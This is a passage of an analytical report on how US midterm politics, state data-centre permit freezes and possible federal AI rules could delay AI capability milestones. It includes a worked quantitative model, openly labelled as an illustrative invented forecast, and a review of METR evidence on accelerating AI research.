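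The companies have also signed contracts that commit them for years. At the end of September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts Alphabet's total at nearly eight times its level a year earlier, Meta's at more than $800 billion, and the combined total for five companies, including Oracle, at more than $3 trillion. A company that signs such a contract mostly gives up the option of waiting, although it may be able to renegotiate or pay to get out.

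The election had no visible effect on this spending before November. The four companies' guidance for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion in July, while polls and local protests were making data centres a campaign issue. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but it blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late. An ordinary election-year effect of 5%, or about $37 billion, could be hidden in these numbers, since nobody knows how much the companies would have spent without an election.

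The big technology companies may find it harder to ignore politics in 2027 because they are running out of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in during the third quarter. If the companies borrow more, lenders will have more say over how fast they build.

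### Why AI shares fell in November

On November 5, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its October 6 record. According to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), the largest companies on the exchange lost $2.5 trillion in market value. Nvidia fell 9%. Xinhua reported that the index was slightly lower still a month later.

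Many analysts blamed the election for the selloff. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, pointed to the governorships that Democrats had won and said the lasting theme would be a slower build-out of data centres (Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*, 2026). Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, went further and described investors as seeing a premature end to the boom.

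The timing gives this explanation some support. AI shares fell on each of the first two days after the vote, so investors began selling them as soon as the results were known. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, calls the sell-off delayed because the market as a whole rose on the first day.

Other analysts pointed to financial pressures. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller companies to raise funds, and the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 500 points four times since mid-October. Investors also doubted whether AI spending would pay off. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record.

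Both explanations are probably partly right, since a delayed site hurts companies with expensive debt most. The fall reflects what investors expected, and they can be wrong about how governors will behave. It also reflects expected profits, which could drop even if the companies build just as much. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts still expected AI capital spending to hold up in 2027.

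### State limits on data centres

State officials began restricting data centres months before the election. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the first statewide moratorium on building them, according to The Week's *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*. Texas, the largest market, followed in August, when an order by its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused about 1,800 projects, as The McDowell News' *Data center politics* reports. Less than a year earlier, Abbott had praised a $40 billion investment by Google.

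The Texas pause then grew. The state's grid operator began auditing requests to connect to the grid on August 3, and on September 21 the environmental regulator stopped issuing permits, which also blocked projects that planned to generate their own power. On October 9, Oregon froze air and water permits until July 2027. These details come from *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), written two days before the election for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres. It found that of the 20 main nominees for governor in ten important states, nine wanted a pause and eleven wanted conditions, with a roughly even split between the parties.

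Conditions on a permit are much less of an obstacle to developers than a state pause on issuing permits. A developer can meet conditions by paying for a grid upgrade or changing a cooling system, but it cannot build without a permit.

Oreskovic describes the November vote as an overwhelming rejection of data centres. A local ballot measure can block projects only in the city or county that passes it, so the races for governor matter more to national capacity. In 12 states, including Georgia, Michigan, Ohio and Texas, the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause (The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*). Gina Hinojosa, who will replace Abbott as governor of Texas in January 2027, repeated in November that the state should issue no new data centre permits until it passes laws to protect residents, according to 凤凰网's *抵制声浪愈演愈烈？* (2026).

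The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31. Barkin and colleagues calculate that a freeze would have lasted about eight months if it ran through the session, and nearly a year if it ran until new laws took effect. Abbott might have lifted the freeze in December, after the grid operator's report.

Analysts have published several estimates of how much capacity, usually measured in gigawatts (GW), such pauses could affect. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In August, the energy research group BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas pause put 20% of planned American capacity at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). The bank UBS made a national estimate on the day of the market fall.

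| Source | Date (2026) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | August | 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay because of Texas |
| Barkin and colleagues | September | 1.5 GW delayed, out of about 20 GW in places with local limits |
| Barkin and colleagues | November 1 | About 30 GW due in 2028 exposed, if pause candidates won wherever they ran |
| UBS | November 5 | About 30% of capacity due in 2028 at risk |
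| Goldman Sachs | November 24 | 52 GW of new capacity expected in 2028 |

Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) makes clear that Goldman's number is the capacity the bank expects to open, not the capacity at risk. Goldman said that policy changes after the midterms could slow the growth, but the published accounts give no figure for that. Applying UBS's 30% to Goldman's forecast or to SemiAnalysis's higher one of 62 GW implies that 16 to 19 GW is at risk.

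Many projects counted as at risk may still be built. Most of the 20 GW in places with local limits already had legal protection or did not need the affected approval until after the pause ended. State freezes cover more kinds of permit, so a larger share of projects will probably be delayed this time.

### From a frozen permit to a later model

A freeze in 2027 would barely affect the computing power available that year. About three-quarters of the 34 GW due in 2027 in the top 20 states is already under construction, while most of the capacity due in 2028 is not. A campus that fails to get its permit in early 2027 might open in 2029 instead of 2028. Installing chips would then take several more months, and training a model on them would take additional time. The first frontier models affected would therefore probably appear in late 2028 or 2029. Under the invented forecast with a median of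 January 2030, the milestone has a 37% chance of arriving by January 2029.

Developers can make up for some of the lost capacity. They often apply for several sites and build on one. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* reports that companies may build only about 35% of what they have announced, and that requests to connect to the Texas grid total more than five times the state's existing supply. When a state rejects a project, the chips, turbines and construction crews meant for it become available to another. A company short of computing power can also shift some from customers to researchers, though it loses revenue.

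Moving a planned data centre is hard because the new site needs electricity. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, describes how slowly the American grid expands, a problem that would remain even if every moratorium ended. Texas accounts for almost 30% of the capacity due in 2028, and other states may not have that much power to spare. Building abroad has also become riskier. In November, Trump threatened enormous taxes on American companies that build data centres in other countries, though he did not say under what law.

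SemiAnalysis's forecast that companies will add about 5 GW a month in 2028 allows a rough estimate of the delay. If 30% of the year's additions slipped, as UBS fears, the country would be about three and a half months behind schedule. If only 7.5% of the 30 GW in states with pause candidates slipped, which is the share SemiAnalysis found under local limits, the delay would be about two weeks. If companies replaced half of the missing capacity elsewhere within the year, the delay would be between about one week and two months.

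If AI progress depends as heavily on computing power as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a milestone in 2029 or 2030 could slip by as much as two months. A federal rule that held back internal use of each new model for 30 days would also cause an estimated two-month delay. The state pauses are much more likely than that rule, because several have already begun and they need no action from Congress or the president. Most of the governors elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2031, whatever the result of the 2028 presidential election.

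## Putting policy scenarios into a quantitative timeline model

In the example below, all the federal policy scenarios combined move the median of an invented forecast by about three days and its 90th percentile by about three months. The median hardly moves because most of the rules would take effect after that date. Readers can reproduce the result with a calculator and substitute their own inputs.

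### What published forecasts assume about government

Most published timeline models have no input for government policy. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI. It then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending would make that training possible, with a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the speed-up from AI doing AI research, and gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With newer data, his model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

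Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links AI development to the whole economy. It includes energy limits and the cost of expanding computing capacity quickly. A single planner chooses all the investment, so there is no separate government to impose a rule. Epoch says users could extend the model to cover labour regulation, taxes and subsidies. A user could also approximate a rule limiting AI training by raising the cost of adding compute. Epoch's 2024 study of whether AI training could keep scaling until 2030 looked at electricity, chip production, data and signal delays between chips, which are all physical or economic limits.

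Surveys and markets deal with policy less directly. Respondents to a 2023 survey of AI researchers had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, and to decide for themselves whether a strict law would count as one. Users of prediction sites such as Metaculus and Manifold forecast when a milestone will actually happen, so they have to allow for regulation, but nobody can tell how much of the resulting date reflects policy.

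| Forecast | Median | Treatment of government policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | No input |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2040 | No input |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition | Assumes no major disruption |
| GATE, 2025 | 2034 | No input, but users can extend it |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, late 2025 | 2030 | Mixed into the date |
| AI Futures Project, since August 2026 | Varies by forecaster and milestone | Excludes a government slowdown |

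The AI Futures Project's forecasters think it is more informative to forecast the fastest feasible path than to guess at various levels of slowdown. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they also changed their model to simulate the leading company's training runs, so users can test rules that take computing power away from AI development.

The AI Futures Project tested one such rule in August 2026. Once companies had fully automated their coding, each would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities, though the forecasters assume that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Their simulation estimates the rule's effects if the government adopted it, but not how likely adoption is.

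To get a calendar date, a forecaster has to combine the two. A forecast that excludes policy is the best starting point.

### The delay from a single rule

Let W be the number of years until the milestone if policy does not change. A rule with drag d starts s years from now and lasts L years. While it is in force, each calendar year brings only 1 − d years' worth of progress. The arrival date, in years from now, is

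- W, if W ≤ s
- s + (W − s)/(1 − d), if s < W ≤ s + (1 − d)L
- W + dL, if W > s + (1 − d)L

In the first case, the milestone arrives before the rule starts. In the second, it arrives while the rule is in force, so the progress remaining when the rule starts takes longer. In the third, it arrives after the rule has ended, delayed by the full amount of time the rule added.

Suppose s = 2.5, d = 0.3 and L = 4. Counting from January 2027, the rule would run from mid-2029 to mid-2033. The SAFE AI Act's main measures would also take effect around mid-2029 if Congress passed it in December 2027.

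| Years to the milestone without the rule (W) | Arrival with the rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | None |
| 4 | 2.5 + 1.5/0.7 = 4.64 | 0.64 years |
| 8 | 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.2 | 1.2 years |

A modeler can easily use the wrong case when W falls shortly before the rule ends. If W is 6, the milestone would arrive at 6 years without the rule, which is before the rule expires at 6.5 years. But developers make only 2.8 years of progress during the rule's four years, so they have made 5.3 years of progress when it expires and still need 0.7. The third case applies, and the milestone arrives at 7.2 years.

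A complete pause has a drag of 1, which would mean dividing by zero in the second case. No milestone can arrive during a pause, so every milestone not reached before it starts is delayed by the full length of the pause. Some proposals come close to a complete pause. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown. If that slowdown stretched a year of progress over a decade, its drag would be 0.9.

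The third case may overstate the delay. While a rule limits training runs, companies can still buy chips and researchers can still develop ideas, and developers could use both to catch up once the rule ends. Forecasters call this advantage an overhang. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof treats it as one of the main problems in designing a slowdown. If developers recovered half of the lost time, the delay would shrink from 1.2 years to 0.6 years.

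### Rules that change or overlap

Rules may tighten or loosen several times before a distant milestone, so it helps to track cumulative progress. Progress by a given date equals elapsed calendar time minus time lost to drag, and the milestone arrives when progress reaches W.

In another scenario, a new president relaxes the same rule to a drag of 0.1 from January 2033 to January 2037. By January 2033, six years have passed and the rule has set progress back by 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 years, so developers have made 4.95 years of progress. For a milestone with W = 8, the remaining 3.05 years of progress take 3.05/0.9 = 3.39 years. The milestone arrives after 9.39 years, a delay of about 1.4 years. If the president had kept the drag at 0.3 until January 2037, the milestone would have arrived after 10.25 years.

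If a crisis in January 2031 also led the government to halt all frontier training for six months, the milestone would come a little under five months later. Developers would lose only 0.35 years of progress during the halt, because the rule would already be slowing them, and they would make that up after 2033 at 0.9 of the normal speed.

When two rules apply at once, the remaining speeds multiply. Drags of 30% and 10% leave 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of normal speed, so the combined drag is 37%, not the sum of 40%.

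### The simulation, step by step

A computer can run thousands of possible futures and count how they turn out.

1. Draw W at random from a forecast that excludes policy.
2. Draw whether Congress enacts a stringent frontier rule in 2027 or 2028, and when it takes effect.
3. Draw the winner of the 2028 presidential election.
4. Draw whether the new president puts a stringent rule into force, using the probability for that party. If so, draw its type and start date.
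5. For each year, draw whether a crisis leads to another rule, and add a lag before it takes effect.
6. At each later inauguration, draw whether each rule survives, using the survival odds for its type of instrument.
7. Move forward one month at a time. Each month, multiply the remaining speeds of all the rules in force, and add that fraction of a month to progress. Stop when progress reaches W.
8. If the milestone counts whichever country reaches it, limit the delay to the time foreign developers need to catch up.
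9. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the arrival dates, and read off the 5,000th and the 9,000th.
10. Repeat with every drag set to zero, using the same draws of W, and compare.

The last step, using the same draws of W for both sets of runs, keeps random variation from hiding a small policy effect. With 10,000 runs, that variation alone moves the median of the invented forecast by about 16 days and its 90th percentile by about 47.

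### A full example

The example below replaces the random draws with six scenarios and uses the invented forecast, which has a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of January 2037.

Congress has a 7% chance of enacting a standing release or training rule before 2029. The example lowers this to 5% because the next president might not enforce the rule, and generously counts it as a training rule. The new president has a 24% chance of putting a stringent rule into force, with a median start in mid-2030. The example splits that 24% by judgment, with half going to light rules (such as an emergency power that nobody uses or a release rule that exempts internal use), a quarter to release rules that cover internal use, and a quarter to training rules.

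Crises can also lead to rules later. If disasters produce rules at a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of at least one such rule from 2031 through 2034 is 18%. Because 71% of futures have no earlier rule, about 13% of all futures get their first rule this way. In the example, such a rule starts in January 2033 and covers internal use.

Each rule lasts four years, a compromise between a rule that the next president ends quickly and one that survives several changes of president. The drags are the central guesses from the earlier comparison of rules. The last two columns show how much later the median and the 90th percentile would be if the scenario were certain to happen.

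| Scenario | Chance | Start | Drag | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stringent rule | 58% | – | 0 | No change | No change |
| Training rule from the 2027–28 Congress | 5% | Mid-2029 | 35% | 3 months | 17 months |
| New president, light rule | 12% | Mid-2030 | 2% | No change | 1 month |
| New president, release rule covering internal use | 6% | Mid-2030 | 12% | No change | 6 months |
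| New president, training rule | 6% | Mid-2030 | 35% | No change | 17 months |
| Rule after a later crisis | 13% | January 2033 | 12% | No change | 6 months |
| All scenarios, weighted by chance | 100% | | | 3 days | 3 months |

The last row gives the dates when the overall chance that the milestone has not arrived falls to 50% and 10%. That overall chance is the average of the chances in each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, so the last row is not an average of the rows above it. In the invented forecast, the chance of no arrival is exp(−0.231 × progress). A rule that has set progress back by 1.4 years therefore multiplies that chance by exp(0.231 × 1.4), or 1.38. By 2037 the weighted average of these factors is 1.067, which moves the 90th percentile later by ln(1.067)/0.231, or 0.28 years, to about April 2037.

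The average delay across all futures is about one month. The median moves little because only the rule from the 2027–28 Congress would start before January 2030, and that scenario has a 5% chance. State pauses on data centres could delay a milestone in 2029 or 2030 by between a week and two months, and would probably move the median more than all the federal scenarios together.

In the same example, if a Democrat wins the 2028 election, the chance of a new presidential rule rises to 30% and the 90th-percentile date moves by 3.7 months. If a Republican wins, the chance falls to 15% and the date moves by 2.8 months. Learning the winner would therefore change the 90th-percentile date by less than a month and would not change the median.

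These figures are for a milestone that only American developers can reach. For a worldwide milestone, the delay can be no longer than Chinese developers' lag behind American ones. If that lag is six months, the combined shift in the 90th percentile falls from three months to two.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Median later by | 90th percentile later by |
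|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 3.3 months |
| Rules half as likely | 2 days | 1.7 months |
| Rules twice as likely | 7 days | 6.5 months |
| Drags at the low end of their ranges | 1 day | 1.3 months |
| Drags at the high end | 6 days | 6.6 months |
| Rules last two years | 3 days | 1.6 months |
| Rules last eight years | 3 days | 6.1 months |
| Rules start a year later | 0 days | 3.2 months |
| Rules start a year earlier | 17 days | 3.3 months |
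| Forecast with a median of one year | 0 days | 0.2 months |
| Forecast with a median of six years | 56 days | 3.2 months |

The effect of policy depends most on how soon the original forecast expects the milestone. With a median of one year, the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving by spring 2030, before most of the rules start, so policy has almost no effect. With a median of six years, policy moves the median by eight weeks, a far larger shift than changing any of the policy inputs produces. The probability of a rule, how much it slows progress and how long it lasts matter about equally to the 90th percentile, since changing any one of them can roughly double or halve the shift.

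Forecasters also revise their dates by much more than any of these amounts. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI agents had improved at coding faster than he expected. A few months earlier, changes to the group's model had pushed back its predicted date for a similar milestone by three to five years.

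The invented forecast also has a shorter tail than some real ones. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, put his median for the Automated Coder in mid-2032 and his 90th percentile in 2085. Adding three months to a date in 2085 is pointless because nobody knows what federal policy will be in the 2060s. For a forecast like that, it makes more sense to report how policy changes the chance of arrival by a fixed year, such as 2035.

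### How much probability lies before 2029

November 2026 evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, suggests that the invented forecast's 37% chance of arrival before January 2029 may be too low for milestones in software and AI research.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of AI models on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. A one-year horizon, about 2,000 working hours, is 6.2 doublings away. If the trend continued, a model would reach it around the start of October 2028, less than four months before the inauguration. Kokotajlo had earlier used a one-year horizon as his median requirement for the Automated Coder, but at an 80% success rate. METR's figure uses 50%, so models would meet his requirement later.

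*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's time horizon data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A doubling time 10% longer would move the one-year horizon to December 2028, still before the inauguration. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift the date by a little over four months, enough to push it into February 2029.

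Naam (2026) raises a bigger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared METR-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap equals five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate, which would put the one-year horizon in spring 2030. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would make even that date too early. His comparison gives good reason to doubt that benchmark horizons measure real research work, although companies may also give their models messier tasks as the models improve.

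METR's other evidence comes from inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main finding that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself is probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

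A forecaster can apply these numbers directly by dividing every waiting time in the hypothetical forecast by the new speed. This makes sense only if the original forecast assumed the older pace and the new pace stays constant.

| Pace of progress | Median | Chance of arrival before January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the invented forecast | January 2030 | 37% |
| 1.3 times as fast | April 2029 | 45% |
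| Twice as fast | Mid-2028 | 60% |
| Three times as fast | January 2028 | 75% |

At twice the pace, the policy scenarios from the full example do not move the median and move the 90th percentile by less than six weeks.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. This is a large change to base mainly on one report about one company. Their simpler methods put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and adjusting their full model to METR's estimate gave February 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

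Others updated less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about the next step, from a superhuman researcher to an AI that matches experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, which could take time to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent runaway progress afterwards.

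How much policy matters therefore depends on the milestone. Well over half of the probability for the automation of AI research may now fall before the next inauguration, while much more of the probability for AI that matches experts at everything may fall after it, when a new president's rules could still make a difference.

### When fast progress brings rules sooner

The full example treats the speed of progress and the chance of a rule as independent, but fast progress probably makes a rule more likely.

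Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, a fast one where the milestone is two years away and a slow one where it is eight. The rule from the first worked example, which starts after 2.5 years, has no effect in the fast world and delays the milestone by 1.2 years in the slow one. If the rule has a 30% chance of adoption in each world, the average delay is 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.18 years.

If incidents raise the chance of a rule to 50% in the fast world and their absence lowers it to 10% in the slow one, the overall chance is still 30%. But the average delay falls by two-thirds, to 0.06 years, because most of the rules now arrive in the fast world, where they come too late to cause any delay.

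A crisis can also bring the rule forward. If the rule started after one year in the fast world, the milestone there would arrive after 1 + 1/0.7 = 2.43 years, a delay of 0.43 years. The average delay would then be about 0.17 years, almost as much as in the independent case. So the link between progress and politics reduces the effect of policy only if governments react too slowly. After the Mythos alarm in 2026, the Commerce Department took two models off the market within weeks, while Congress had passed nothing by December.

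In a simulation, a forecaster can allow for this by making the yearly chance of a crisis depend on progress, for example by doubling it once the milestone is less than a year away. The lag between a crisis and the resulting rule should depend on the type of rule, with a few weeks for a directive and about nine months for a statute.

Fast progress may also make some rules slow research more. A rule that makes companies use older models for research slows their work more as the milestone approaches, so assuming a constant slowdown would overstate the early delay and understate the late one.

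### Policy that is already in the data

A forecast built from trends already includes the effect of policies that were in force while the trend formed. If existing rules reduce the pace by 2% and a new law raises the total reduction to 12%, the pace falls from 98% to 88% of the unregulated rate. The new slowdown relative to the trend is 1 − 0.88/0.98, or about 10%, and using 12% would count the existing rules twice. The error is small today because federal rules have slowed American training so little. It would be much larger for a forecaster who fitted a trend to data from 2031, after two years of a strict training rule, and then applied that rule's full slowdown again.

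Brendan Halstead made a comparable point about unreliable models in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These models have already slowed the engineers who use them, so the trend in engineers' productivity includes that slowdown. But if unreliability proves harder to fix than other weaknesses, it could slow progress more in future than it has so far. Similarly, a forecaster should adjust for policy only to the extent that it becomes stricter or looser than it was while the trend formed.

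METR's time horizons pose a different problem. They come from public models, so a release rule that exempted internal use would make progress look slower than it was. A forecaster could also overestimate progress. METR's 3.6-month doubling time already reflects any speed-up AI gives its developers, so assuming a trend twice as fast because of METR's report on Anthropic would count much of the same acceleration twice.

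Chinese competition limits how long an American training rule can delay a worldwide milestone, and that limit also depends on policy. Chinese developers' lag of four to eight months partly reflects American controls on chip exports. If a new president loosened those controls, the lag would probably shrink, and the training rule could then cause less delay. A forecaster who loosens export controls in a scenario but leaves the lag fixed will overestimate the delay.
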